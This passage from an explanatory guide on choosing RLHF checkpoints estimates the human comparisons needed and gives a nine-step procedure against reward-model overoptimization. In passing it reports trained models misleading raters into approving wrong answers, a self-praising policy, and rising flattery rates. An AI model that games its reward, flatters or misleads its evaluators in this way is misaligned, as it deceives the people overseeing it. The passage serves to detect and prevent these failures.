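Once automatic scores have reduced a sweep to two or three candidates, human comparisons become affordable. The number needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For a true preference rate p, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% if the number of comparisons is

n = ( 1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

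| True preference rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

At *AlpacaFarm*'s price for quick human ratings, 780 comparisons would cost about $235. If each comparison took ten minutes and raters were paid $21 an hour, the total would be about $2,700. Comparing three finalists in pairs triples the cost. Keeping the overall chance of a false result near 5% also raises the number of comparisons per pair from 780 to about 1,040.

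Each comparison should use a different prompt, because rating three pairs of answers once each provides more information than rating one pair three times. The prompts should also be new, so that luck in the automatic evaluation doesn't carry over to these comparisons.

A developer who only has to pick one of two models can use fewer comparisons. If people truly prefer one of them 55% of the time, a majority of 200 votes will favor it about 92% of the time. The larger sample matters more when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the developer wants to claim that one model is better.

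Human ratings of the finalists can't recover a good run that the automatic score has already eliminated. Raters also miss some faults. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after the model's RLHF training, and a larger sample would only have measured that approval more precisely, so some of the final questions should have known answers.

### A selection procedure

The steps below combine results from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

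1. **Reserve prompts and set limits.** Keep one set of prompts for choosing and another for the final evaluation, as OpenAI did in its summarization project. Set maximum rates for flattery and factual errors before seeing any results. xAI published no such limit for Grok 4.1, whose flattery rate rose.
2. **Search β and learning rate together, and save checkpoints.** Mahadik and colleagues recommend the joint search, and Rafailov and colleagues' runs with the smallest β were best long before the end of training.
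3. **For PPO, consider an ensemble with a small KL penalty.** This combination prevented overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' simulation. Use separately pretrained reward models if they are available, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that they worked better.
4. **Score the runs with a judge from another model family.** In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a judge that had not seen the preference data revealed more overoptimization. Have it compare pairs of answers directly, which greatly reduced ties in Landesberg's test.
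5. **Check the judge against people on a few runs.** Choose runs that differ in β and answer length. High overall correlation was a poor guide to selection in Landesberg's test, and consistent scores were a poor guide to human agreement in Tiwari's.
6. **Look for a lasting decline within each run.** Use an earlier checkpoint if the independent score peaks and then falls. Two declines in a row are a reasonable signal to investigate, but Zhang and colleagues tested that rule only in simulation.
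7. **Compare the leading runs at similar answer lengths.** *ODIN*'s experiments showed that a higher win score can come with much longer answers. Treat equal KL as a weaker match, because Dai and colleagues found that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar responses, which KL doesn't identify.
8. **Read samples and test for specific faults.** Reading exposed Liu and colleagues' self-praising policy, and questions with known answers exposed Wen and colleagues' misleading ones.
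9. **Have people compare the remaining finalists on new prompts.** InstructGPT's developers used human ratings to choose their final PPO checkpoints. Plan for about 780 comparisons per pair to detect a 55% preference, and reject any model that exceeds the limits set in step 1, even if people prefer it. OpenAI made a similar commitment after the GPT-4o update.
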